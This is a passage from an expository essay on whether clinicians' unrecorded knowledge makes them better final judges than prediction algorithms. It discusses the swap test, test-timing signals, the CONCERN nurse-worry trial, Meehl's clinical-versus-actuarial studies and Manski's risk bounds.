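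Other observations are hard to put into words. Nurses often recognize by intuition, rather than from routine measurements, that a patient is getting worse, according to *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015). The researchers reviewed earlier studies to find out what triggers this worry, so that nurses could describe it and get help sooner. If such research succeeds, nurses will be able to chart some of the signs behind their worry.

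Clinicians may also know about a patient's life or family. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe an algorithm that plans hospital discharges. It might send home a patient who can't walk even on level ground, because its data don't show that his building has stairs at the entrance and more stairs up to his bedroom. The holiday when the woman with diabetes skipped her injections is another example.

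Finally, a clinician may know that the record is wrong or misleading. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, point out that the date on a diabetes code shows when the disease was diagnosed, not when it began. The billing code for a visit may reflect an insurer's payment rules more than the patient's reason for coming. They cite one study in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses. A doctor who chose a code for payment reasons knows not to rely on it, but an algorithm receives the code without that information.

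### Information and impression

Some of what influences a clinician's judgment doesn't help predict what will happen to the patient. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) mentions a study of Louisiana judges who gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. An upsetting event unrelated to the patient could distort a doctor's diagnosis in the same way.

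A real sign of illness can also add nothing if the record already contains the same information. Suppose 1,000 people arrive at emergency rooms with internal bleeding. Half have low hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and doctors notice who looks pale. The invented figures below show how many need urgent treatment.

| | Pale | Not pale |
|---|---|---|
| Low hemoglobin | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
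| Normal hemoglobin | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Everyone | 250 of 500 (50%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

Pallor is useful to a doctor who has no blood results. Its likelihood ratio, the number by which a finding multiplies the odds of a condition, is about 1.9 in the whole group. But once the doctor knows the hemoglobin level, the ratio is exactly 1, so pale patients are no more likely to need treatment than anyone else with the same result.

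A cue therefore adds information only if it predicts the outcome among patients with the same recorded data. The holiday story may not add any. The woman's blood tests already show that her body makes some insulin, which could be why she felt well without injections. If so, her doctor is counting one fact twice. The story would add information if, among people with the same test results, those who had coped without insulin were more likely to have MODY.

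### The swap test

Alur and colleagues designed a statistical test for whether experts have extra information of this kind. It works as follows.

1. Choose the data that the algorithm receives, and find pairs of patients whose data are identical or nearly so.
2. Measure how accurate the experts' judgments were for all these patients.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two judgments, so that each patient gets the one the expert made about the other. Then measure the accuracy again.
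4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and count how often the scrambled judgments do at least as well as the real ones.

If the experts relied only on the recorded data, with some random variation, swapping should make no difference on average, because the two patients in each pair looked the same in those data. If swapping almost always makes the judgments worse, the experts must have responded to something outside the data that predicts the outcome. No algorithm using only the same data could detect this, because it cannot distinguish two patients whose data are identical.

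The test can detect extra information even when the experts are less accurate than the algorithm. Alur and colleagues explain this with a simple model, Y = X + U. Here Y is the outcome, such as the severity of an illness, X is the part that the recorded data reveal, and U is the part that only the expert can see. (They also include random noise, which doesn't affect the point.) The algorithm predicts X. The expert judges only whether each part is above or below average, and counts +1 or −1 for each. Two invented patients with the same recorded data might look like this:

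| Patient | X | U | Outcome | Algorithm's prediction | Expert's prediction | Expert's prediction after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +1 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 8 | −1 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The algorithm's prediction is off by 1 for each patient and the expert's by 7, so their total squared errors are 2 and 98. The expert used a poor scale but correctly placed patient A above patient B, which the algorithm could not do. Swapping the expert's two predictions would therefore raise the expert's total to 106.

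### Patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 people who came to the emergency rooms of three US hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors have to decide whether to admit these patients or send them home. To help them decide, they commonly use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and is based on nine facts about the patient, including hemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has fainted. Guidelines suggest that people who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

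The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have a bad outcome. They defined this as needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or returning to the hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome. The table compares the doctors' decisions with two simple rules.

| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of bad outcomes caught | Share of other patients sent home |
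|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Those scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Those scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors had the lowest share of correct decisions, but that measure counts a missed bleed and an unnecessary night in the hospital as equally bad, which few doctors would accept. The rule with a cut-off of 7 made the most correct decisions, but it would have sent home more than a quarter of the people who went on to have a bad outcome. A cut-off of 1 is a fairer comparison. It caught almost as many bad outcomes as the doctors did and admitted fewer people who didn't need it.

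The researchers then found 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts. In most pairs, swapping the decisions wouldn't have changed the number of errors, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both had the same outcome. In 42 of the other 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who had a bad outcome and sent the other home. In two, they had done the reverse. Doctors who were guessing would get at least 42 of the 44 right about once in 18 billion attempts. When the researchers paired almost everyone, including 265 pairs that didn't match exactly, swapping mattered in 70 pairs, and the doctors were right in 66 of them.

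The doctors clearly had useful information that was missing from the nine facts. It is harder to judge how much, because they admitted most patients and the test can detect their knowledge only where they treated similar patients differently. Some of that information may also have been in the record. For instance, blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them. If a patient has had little contact with the health system, the record may not mention these drugs, so the doctor would have to ask. Other patients' records do list them, and a larger algorithm could use that information.

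The decision to admit may also affect the outcome. An admitted patient may receive a procedure that nobody would have performed if the patient had gone home, which makes the admission look correct in retrospect. The researchers think this problem is limited because specialists, rather than the emergency doctors, usually decided on procedures, and because a patient's return after being sent home counted as a bad outcome. They still list it as a limitation of the method.

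If the algorithm uses whole genomes, researchers can't pair patients with matching data, because only identical twins come close to matching. Alur and colleagues also allow for pairing patients who received the same prediction from a particular algorithm. In the diabetes example, researchers could pair people with the same genetic score and check whether doctors had suspected MODY more often in those who turned out to have it. A positive result would show that doctors had information missing from that score, though a better algorithm might still be able to extract the same information from the genome.

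### Forecasts in intensive care

A more direct approach would be to compare clinicians' forecasts with an algorithm's. In intensive care, for example, researchers could compare doctors' estimates of each new patient's chance of survival with those of APACHE, a system that calculates the risk of death from measurements and medical history. Lee notes that recent studies of outcome prediction seldom include clinicians' forecasts, though older studies did so more often. One reason is that clinicians don't normally record these forecasts, so researchers have to ask for them. Lee also notes that the cases algorithms predict most accurately tend to be those in which clinicians can already see the likely outcome.

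A doctor who expects a patient to die may advise the family to stop life support, and the patient's death then makes the forecast correct. Even with a good set of forecasts, researchers would have to separate what the doctor foresaw from what the doctor's advice caused to show that the doctor had seen something APACHE missed.

### How suspicion gets into the record

Clinicians leave traces of what they suspect even when they don't write it down. A doctor who is worried about a patient orders a test at an unusual hour, and the computer stores the time. Agniel and colleagues studied these traces in the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006. For 272 kinds of laboratory test, they compared how well the test's result and its timing predicted whether a patient would be alive three years after that period ended. Timing meant the hour, the day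 of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind.

People with normal white blood cell counts lived longer on average, as one would expect, since an abnormal count can be a sign of infection, leukemia or other illness. But the timing of the test could reverse this pattern.

| Comparison | Normal count | Abnormally low count | Abnormally high count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal at 4 am, abnormal at 4 pm | 85.4% survived | 93.0% survived | 91.4% survived |
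| Normal within a day of the last test, abnormal after at least a year | 78.9% survived | 97.4% survived | 95.3% survived |

The timing of a test is a sign of the patient's condition, not a cause of it. Doctors mostly see very sick patients in the middle of the night, and they rarely repeat a blood count within a day unless they are concerned. For 174 kinds of test, either the result or the timing improved on a prediction of survival from age, sex and race. The timing predicted survival better than the result did in 118 of them (68%). The researchers think a 4 am order reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, most of which the record does not otherwise contain.

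Hospital routine explains some of the effect. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of research on daily rhythms, points out that hospitals usually draw blood early in the morning so that the results are ready for the doctors' rounds. A 4 am sample may therefore show only that the patient was staying in the hospital. Agniel and colleagues found that this accounted for some but not all of the link between the hour of the test and survival. They also deliberately used simple models with one kind of test at a time, so their results don't show that timing would matter as much in a model that had the patient's full history.

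Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, asked how well a model could predict outcomes from what clinicians did, without data on what they found. They used hospital bills from 42.9 million admissions at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The bills listed the tests, drugs and procedures each patient received, but not test results, vital signs or notes. The model also used basic facts such as age, sex, insurance and type of admission. The charges came only from the first calendar day, which for someone who arrived at 11:30 pm covered half an hour of care.

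The researchers compared their results with published ones from models that used full electronic records. They used the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Outcome | Bills and basic facts | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
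| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The models with full records had an average of about 217,000 pieces of data per patient, compared with 120 for the simpler model, according to *Behind the paper*, an account by the same researchers. The researchers suspect that many impressive models are "looking over the shoulders" of clinicians and turning their existing suspicions into numbers.

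The results make this plausible but don't prove it. Age and the type of admission already supplied much of the model's accuracy, and neither is a clinician's hunch. Two sources of data can also support equally good predictions without one depending on the other, so a model with full records may have relied mainly on test results. The remaining gap is also larger than it looks, since the full records cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs of patients from 11% to 5% when predicting deaths. The two sets of models used different hospitals and patients, so the comparison is approximate.

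### When the algorithm repeats what the doctor suspected

If an algorithm's prediction depends partly on a doctor's suspicion, the doctor can't treat it as an independent opinion. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient with chest pain has a 20% chance of a heart attack, so she orders a test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The program has learned to associate troponin orders with heart attacks, and it flags the patient as high risk. In past patients, a flag multiplied the odds of a heart attack by four. If the doctor applies that figure to her own estimate, she counts her own suspicion twice, raising the odds from 1:4 to 1:1 and the chance from 20% to 50%.

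But the program raised the flag because she had ordered the test. The flag reflects only her own suspicion, so its likelihood ratio for her is 1 and her estimate should stay at 20%. These numbers are invented, but Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a similar error, in which the test comes back normal and the doctor rules out the disease, but the model still gives a high risk because the test was ordered. A good track record would not protect the doctor from this mistake, because the flag did separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones in the past, partly by drawing on the judgment of the doctors who had examined them.

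When an algorithm that uses doctors' orders predicts better than doctors, its accuracy still depends partly on their judgment. If a hospital gave it the final decision and doctors stopped ordering tests on suspicion, it would lose some of the data that made it accurate. The same could happen more gradually if doctors waited for the algorithm's warning before investigating. Doctors might also order more tests to find out why the algorithm had flagged a patient. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn that such changes would make new data differ from the model's training data.

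Developers can check how much a model relies on clinicians' suspicions, as reflected in the tests they order. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model built on laboratory results. It lists tests ordered on clinical suspicion among its sources of bias, and uses control analyses to measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to the predictions. A stricter check would be to run a model where every patient gets the same tests at the same hours. The timing would then not reflect suspicion, and the model would have to rely on the results.

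Genomic data has less of this problem because a person's DNA stays the same whatever the doctor suspects. But doctors choose whose DNA to send for testing. About one in five people in the Exeter study had MODY, far more than among young people with diabetes in general, largely because doctors had referred those they thought might have it. If doctors instead sent samples from everyone on insulin, the proportion would fall, and a probability calibrated on the referred patients would be wrong for the new group.

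### Using nurses' worry on purpose

An algorithm can also deliberately use clinicians' suspicion. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* reports that nurses who are worried about a patient check on that patient more often and add comments to the chart, but colleagues rarely look at these comments. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a worrying number in red or put a colored sheet at the front, but electronic records offer no equally visible signal. The researchers therefore built CONCERN, a program that estimates how worried the nurses are.

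Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a program that analyzes how often and when nurses assess a patient. The program uses the previous 24 hours of records to predict whether the patient will deteriorate in the next 24. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name, which doctors and nurses see when they log in. The icon doesn't interrupt anyone or start any treatment, so clinicians still make the final decision.

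Rossetti and colleagues tested CONCERN in 74 units at four hospitals in the northeastern United States, including 21 intensive care units. They randomly assigned 37 units to show the icon and 37 to work as usual. The trial ran for a year in each of two hospital systems, between October 2020 and October 2022, and its analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. The researchers left out patients in palliative care and those who had asked not to be resuscitated. These are the results in the 2024 preprint, after adjustment for differences such as age and other illnesses:

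| Outcome | Units with CONCERN compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Risk of death in the hospital | 35.6% lower |
| Risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection | 7.5% lower |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 24.9% higher |
| Length of stay | About 9% shorter |

The adjusted ratio for length of stay was 0.914, a reduction of 8.6%, though the preprint's summary gives 11.2%. There were 181 deaths among 33,024 stays with CONCERN and 265 among 27,869 without it. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarizes medical research for doctors, gives these rates as 0.55% and 0.95%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. That is a large benefit from a system that shows clinicians a colored icon. The rise in transfers to intensive care is consistent with doctors acting earlier on what nurses had noticed.

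However, that rise also makes the result for deaths harder to interpret. According to the preprint, the analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event. If a patient went unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later, the transfer counted but the death did not. Units with CONCERN transferred more patients, so more of their later deaths could have gone uncounted. The preprint's main figures don't show how large this effect was. Counting everyone who died in each group, regardless of earlier events, would help settle the question.

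The trial also compared CONCERN with no icon, rather than with an icon that used only vital signs and blood results, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' knowledge and how much simply from having an extra warning. There is some reason to credit the nurses' knowledge, since NEJM Journal Watch notes that warning systems based on physiological measurements have had mixed results.

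Sarah Rossetti, who led the CONCERN trial, says in Columbia's account that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* explains that nurses change how they measure a patient when they are concerned. If a hospital replaced nurses' rounds with sensors that took readings every ten minutes, it would collect far more data but lose this signal. The signal would also weaken if nurses came to trust a green icon and skipped the extra visit they would otherwise have made.

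### Recording the consultation

Software that records a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes could put more of what clinicians know into the record. If it was still recording as the woman left the room, it might have caught her remark about her holiday. But summaries leave things out, and the software could easily have dropped an aside like that from the notes. If the hospital kept the full recording, another algorithm could still find the remark later.

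A sound recording would help less with the other kinds of unrecorded information. It would miss a patient's pallor unless somebody mentioned it, and the stairs to his bedroom unless somebody asked about his home. It would also miss the reason for a nurse's worry if she couldn't put it into words. It could help correct a misleading record, for example if a patient explained that she had never taken a drug on her medication list. But the transcript could also introduce errors, such as the wrong name for the drug.

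More complete notes would not by themselves show that the gap had closed. Researchers would need to test whether clinicians' judgments still improved predictions once the algorithm had the recording. They could not do this by pairing patients, because no two conversations are the same. For such cases, Alur and colleagues suggest training one model on the recorded data alone and another on the same data plus the expert's judgment, then comparing them on new patients. If the second model did better, the doctors' judgments would probably contain information that the first model had not extracted from the recording. The doctors might have seen it in the room, or they might have understood the same words better.

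## Whether extra information makes the clinician the better final judge

The emergency doctors who treated people with internal bleeding had useful information that the nine-item score lacked, but their decisions were not clearly better than those the score's usual cut-off would have produced. A person can have more information than a formula and still make no better decisions, and psychologists have studied how often this happens since before hospitals had computers.

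### Meehl's comparison

Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, compares two ways of turning data about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, somebody thinks about the evidence, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and forms an opinion. In the actuarial method, a fixed formula based on past outcomes produces the prediction without human judgment. Either method can use both numbers and impressions. A formula can include a nurse's note that a patient is withdrawn, and a psychiatrist can interpret a numerical test score by intuition.

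Meehl found about 20 studies in which researchers had tried both methods. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every one. (Meehl had originally scored one study for the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.)

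In several of these studies, the clinicians had much more information than the algorithm. In 1943, Sarbin compared college counselors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record. The counselors had both, plus other test results, a personality inventory, notes from a preliminary interview, and an eight-page form that asked about hobbies and the books at home. They then interviewed each student themselves. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

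Jack Sawyer reviewed the research in 1966, including comparisons in which clinicians had interviews or other information that the formula lacked. He still found no evidence in the clinicians' favor.

William Grove later led a much larger search, published in full with his colleagues in 2000. They found 136 studies that had used both clinicians and formulas to predict something about health or human behavior. Grove and Meehl counted one method as more accurate only if its margin was at least as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in eight, and the two were roughly even in the other 64.

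In nearly half the studies neither side clearly won, so "formulas beat experts" is too strong a summary. Grove and Meehl would still choose the formula in those cases because it usually costs less. They also looked for a field in which clinicians did better, but the eight studies that favored clinicians had no obvious feature in common. Chance, combined with the clinicians' extra data, might explain those results. More experience or training made little difference. According to the 2000 paper, clinicians did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview, which is surprising if one expects meeting the patient to be their main advantage.

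A hospital that uses both the formula and the doctor's judgment still needs somebody to choose which prediction to act on when they disagree. For example, the formula may predict that a patient will recover at home while the doctor predicts that she won't.

Doctors might also object that these are averages, whereas they treat one patient at a time. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette and can choose between two revolvers. One has one live round and five empty chambers, and the other has five live rounds and one empty chamber. The odds clearly matter to his choice, even though he will play only once.

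This reply justifies using averages to choose for one person, but it doesn't show that averages are the right test of every medical task. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary’s Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that Meehl's result depends on a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and predictions being judged only on average. Deciding whether the woman with diabetes has type 1 fits these conditions fairly well, but diagnosing a patient who might have any of 7,000 rare disorders fits them less well.

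### The broken leg

Meehl himself provided the best-known argument for overriding a formula. In Grove and Meehl's retelling, a sociologist has an equation that gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is immobilized in a hip cast. Nobody should still expect him to go. Psychologists call this a broken-leg case, in which a rare fact outside the formula makes its prediction plainly wrong.

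People who build formulas leave such facts out because each one is rare. But there may be many of them, and together they could affect a sizable share of patients. Grove and Meehl accept this and call broken-leg cases one of the most important subjects for research in clinical psychology.

In a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Meehl allowed clinicians to override the formula if the situation was as clear as a broken leg. Otherwise, he thought they should do so "very, very seldom". The standard is strict because both the broken leg and its effect are almost certain, since anyone can see the cast and everyone knows how it affects walking.

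The holiday story about the woman with diabetes falls short on the second point. Her doctor can be fairly sure she skipped her injections, if she is telling the truth. But some people with type 1 diabetes still make some insulin in the first years after diagnosis, so feeling well for a week without them is weak evidence of a faulty gene.

Grove and Meehl also argue from arithmetic. When a clinician and a formula disagree about a yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of them is right. They score the same wherever they agree, so a clinician who was right in most disagreements would be more accurate overall. But the studies show that clinicians are usually no more accurate than the formula, so they usually aren't right in most disagreements.

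Grove and Meehl first take this to mean that broken-leg overrides tend to be wrong, but they add that clinicians also disagree with formulas because they weigh the same data differently from one day to the next. These disagreements could outnumber the broken-leg overrides and hide their value. The invented figures below show how this could happen when a doctor disagrees with the formula on 200 of 1,000 predictions.

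| Reason for the disagreement | Cases | Doctor right | Formula right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken-leg fact | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Different weighing of the same data | 180 | 70 | 110 |
| Total | 200 | 88 | 112 |

The doctor makes 24 fewer correct predictions than the formula, even though 90% of her broken-leg overrides are right. She would make 40 fewer than the formula if she gave up only those overrides, and 16 more if she kept them and followed the formula everywhere else. A doctor's overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of override she should give up. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds.

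In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed experiments in which clinicians saw the formula's conclusion and could accept or reject it. The research was limited, but all of it showed that the clinicians would have been more accurate overall if they had always followed the formula. They concluded that clinicians "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'", as quoted in Manski's *Credible Ecological Inference for Personalized Medicine* (2016).

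Leli and Filskov, for example, tested a rule for diagnosing mental decline caused by brain damage. It was correct in 83% of new cases. Clinicians without the rule were correct in 58% to 63%, depending on the group, and those who saw its results were correct in 68% to 75%. Seeing the results improved their judgment, but they would have done better by copying the rule's answers. However, the clinicians worked from the same test data as the rule, so they had little opportunity to find an unusual fact that would justify overriding it. The study is better evidence about how people weigh data than about whether a doctor who has met the patient should ever override the rule.

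Doctors who believe their overrides are better than average could check by keeping a tally. Grove and Meehl suggest that a supervised clerk could record a clinic's hits and misses until there are a few hundred cases. A formula's track record is of limited use in choosing between the formula and a doctor if nobody knows the doctor's track record.

### Observing and combining

Clinicians may lose accuracy when they combine their observations, even if the observations are good. Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, shows this. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports that expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients. All the patients died, so Einhorn could compare the doctors' judgments with how long each patient had lived.

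The pathologists recorded particular features of each biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The correlations between these overall ratings and survival were all close to zero, and in some cases higher ratings went with longer survival. Einhorn then entered the recorded features into a regression, which finds the weights that best fit the outcomes, and the features did predict survival.

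The regression's only biopsy data were what the same doctors had recorded. They had noticed features that helped predict survival, but their overall ratings didn't reflect that information. The comparison was a little unfair, because the doctors rated the severity of the disease and the regression predicted survival. The regression also used the patients' outcomes to set its weights, whereas a pathologist may never learn how long a patient lived. Even so, a patient whose doctor relied on the overall rating would not have benefited from the information about survival in the features the doctor had noticed.

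Wittman found something similar in psychiatry in 1941, when she tried to predict how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. She used a scale of 30 items, some of which were highly interpretive judgments by psychiatrists, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. She also set the weights by judgment, drawing on earlier research. Grove and Meehl's figures for 343 patients imply that the scale put about 81% in the right one of five outcome groups, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. The comparison probably favored the staff, because they also judged the outcomes, and their earlier forecasts may have influenced those judgments.

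Dawes concludes that people, and especially experts, are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. Combining it is hard partly because the pieces are measured on different scales. A doctor can know that a faster pulse and lower hemoglobin are both bad signs without knowing how many extra heartbeats a minute are as worrying as a hemoglobin level one gram per deciliter lower.

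Another difficulty is that experts judge inconsistently. Researchers have built formulas that imitate an expert by finding the weights that best reproduce the expert's judgments. Such a formula is not fitted to real outcomes and uses no information that the expert lacks. Yet when Goldberg did this for 29 clinical psychologists who were distinguishing neurosis from psychosis, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated for 26 of them. Dawes thinks the formula keeps the expert's general policy and removes the variation caused by irrelevant circumstances.

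These studies suggest using unrecorded clinical information as an input to the formula. Sawyer thought clinicians might contribute most by putting their judgments into an objective form that a formula could combine with the other data. The doctor of the woman with diabetes could rate her suspicion of a faulty gene from 0 to 10 before seeing the genetic score. If researchers collected such ratings for enough patients whose diagnoses they later confirmed, they could work out how much weight to give them. The doctor wouldn't have to explain her suspicion, as long as she rated it consistently from patient to patient. But no formula can have a tested weight for a fact that hardly ever occurs, so this method would not handle broken-leg cases.

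### What a formula leaves open

The psychologists studied how well clinicians use extra information in practice, while the economist Charles Manski asks what a clinician could correctly infer from it. Manski (2018) points out in *Credible ecological inference for medical decisions with personalized risk assessment* that if a clinician knew the true risk for patients given both the formula's data and an extra cue, decisions based on that risk would on average be at least as good as decisions based on the formula alone. At worst, the cue would not change her decisions. Clinicians who had useful extra information but did no better than the formula must therefore have misjudged the risk. Dawes, Faust and Meehl blamed a tendency to give the extra cue too much weight.

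A doctor who notices a cue that the formula doesn't include usually doesn't know the true risk for patients with that cue, but the formula's risk sets limits on it. Suppose a formula gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk of a disease, and 100 of them are sick. If 800 of the patients have the cue, the risk among those 800 can't exceed 100 in 800, or 12.5%, even if every sick patient has the cue. If 200 have the cue, the risk among them could be as high as 50%, and if only 50 have it, as high as 100%. The risk could also be zero in all three cases, because all 100 sick patients could be among those without the cue.

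| Share of patients with the cue | Lowest possible risk given the cue | Highest possible risk given the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 0% | 100% |

If p is the formula's risk and q is the share of patients at that risk who have the cue, the risk for patients with the cue lies between max(0, (p + q − 1)/q) and min(1, p/q). The lower limit is above zero only when sick patients outnumber patients without the cue. If p were 60% and q were 80%, then out of 1,000 patients, 600 would be sick and 200 would lack the cue. Between 400 and 600 of the 800 patients with the cue would be sick, so their risk would be between 50% and 75%.

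Manski gives the example of a US National Cancer Institute tool that estimates a 9% lifetime risk of breast cancer for a 40-year-old woman with a particular history. The tool doesn't account for alcohol use, and a survey found that 3.4% of American women drink heavily. If the share is the same among women with her history, the risk for those who don't drink heavily must be between 5.8% and 9.3%. For heavy drinkers, it could be anything from 0% to 100%.

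No doctor believes that heavy drinking either prevents breast cancer or guarantees it. Manski therefore proposes that clinicians state limits they can defend and combine these with the formula. Suppose a doctor assumes that heavy drinkers have between one and two times the risk of other women. These made-up limits would narrow the range from 0–100% to about 9–17%. The doctor has used her judgment without having to guess an exact risk, and anyone who disagrees can see which assumption to challenge.

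A range of possible risks is sometimes enough to settle the decision. If a preventive treatment is worth having only above a 25% risk, the heavy drinker should decline it, because her risk is between 9% and 17%. If the threshold is 15%, her risk could be on either side of it. For such cases, Manski considers minimax regret, a rule that picks the action whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. In the simple model of benefit and harm used earlier for prostate cancer, the loss from a wrong choice grows with the distance between the true risk and the threshold. The woman's risk could be as much as six percentage points below the threshold but just over two above it, so under minimax regret she should go without the treatment.

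The formula leaves the widest range for rare cues, but doctors have the least experience with them. Suppose a doctor has treated 200 patients with a 10% risk of being sick, and ten of them had a cue that occurs in 5% of such patients. Even if the cue has no effect on risk, there is about a 26% chance that at least two of the ten were sick. The doctor could then easily remember the cue as doubling the risk.

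A broken leg is also rare, and an equation that predicts moviegoing doesn't include its effect either. The sociologist can still judge that effect without having met ten professors in hip casts, because people know from everyday experience that someone in a hip cast can't easily go out. In medicine, the equivalent might be knowledge of a well-established mechanism, such as how a drug interferes with a blood test. Dawes, Faust and Meehl also thought that judgments based on theory might sometimes be better than those based only on past frequencies. A doctor's case for overriding the algorithm is much weaker if it rests only on a few patients who seemed similar.

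### Missed heart attacks

Most of the studies Meehl knew were small, and many were about students or prisoners. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer studied emergency doctors' frequent decisions about whether to test a patient for a heart attack. They trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk and looked for cases where the doctors' decisions didn't match the predicted risk.

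A mismatch between the doctor's decision and the algorithm's prediction doesn't prove that the doctor was wrong. The doctor might have tested a low-risk patient because the man was sweating and gray, or sent a high-risk patient home because her pain began when she lifted a box. The data might not include either fact. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used what happened to patients afterward to judge whether the doctor or the algorithm was right.

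The low-risk patients whom doctors tested rarely benefited. Many of the high-risk patients whom doctors did not test went on to have serious problems, and some died. If doctors had had good hidden reasons for these choices, the tests should often have found something and the untested patients should have stayed well. The doctors were testing too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. A financial incentive to order more tests, or to order fewer, would not easily explain both errors.

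Bad outcomes among untested patients don't prove that testing would have helped, because some of those patients may have been too frail for the treatment that would have followed. The researchers addressed this with a natural experiment. Staff on some emergency shifts test more patients than staff on others, and patients don't choose their shift for that reason, so patients on different shifts should be similar even in ways the data don't record. High-risk patients did better when they arrived during shifts with more testing, but low-risk patients did not.

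Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors rely on too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought clinicians handled extra cues in a similar way. This explanation is consistent with the study of internal bleeding, because the same doctor can notice something important about one patient and miscalculate the risk of the next. The heart-attack results are about groups of patients, so doctors may still have been right to disagree with the algorithm in individual cases.

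### When the algorithm also has private information

The older comparisons leave out the situation of a doctor and an algorithm that reads the genome, in which each has information the other lacks. Grove and Meehl excluded such studies, including only those in which both sides had the same data or one side had everything the other had. In most of the included studies, the clinician had all the formula's data and more, and the formula never had more data than the clinician.

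Extra information still doesn't guarantee a better judgment when the algorithm uses data the clinician can't see. Sarbin's counselors failed to predict better than an equation that used two numbers they could see. They would have been even less likely to do so if the equation had also used a third informative number hidden from them. Similarly, the doctor treating the woman with diabetes can't claim the final decision merely because the doctor knows about the holiday.

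The algorithm won't necessarily judge better than the doctor. A doctor's private information may be worth more than the algorithm's in one disease and less in another, and studies that never gave the formula private data can't show which. Adding predictors doesn't always improve a formula either. Dawes notes that ordinary regression needs about 15 or 20 cases per predictor before its fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. At that ratio, a formula using a million genetic variants would need data from at least 15 million people. Geneticists have methods that need far fewer, but the success of formulas with few predictors doesn't show that those methods work.

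Dawes's explanation for that success also fits genome algorithms poorly. He thinks simple formulas do well because people have already chosen good predictors and know whether each one raises or lowers the outcome. For graduate students at the University of Oregon, an equally weighted sum of three measures (test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college) had a correlation of 0.48 with later faculty ratings. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19, though that figure came from just 23 students. Equal weights worked because everybody knew that higher grades were a good sign. Nobody knows in advance whether each of a million variants raises or lowers the outcome, so the algorithm has to learn the direction of each effect as well as its size.

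For similar reasons, a polygenic score may not work well in a new clinic. Grove and Meehl tell clinics not to worry too much about borrowing a formula from elsewhere, since even crude weights often remain useful, unless they have good reason to think their patients are very different. Polygenic scores often fall under that exception because their weights can fail in people whose ancestry differs from that of the people used to develop the score.

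The advice to have clinicians make observations and a formula combine the information has better support. It also fits genome data, since Exomiser helped little with the eye patients until it was given terms for their symptoms. In both the Hodgkin's study and the eye-disease study, done half a century apart, the computer depended on what doctors had seen.

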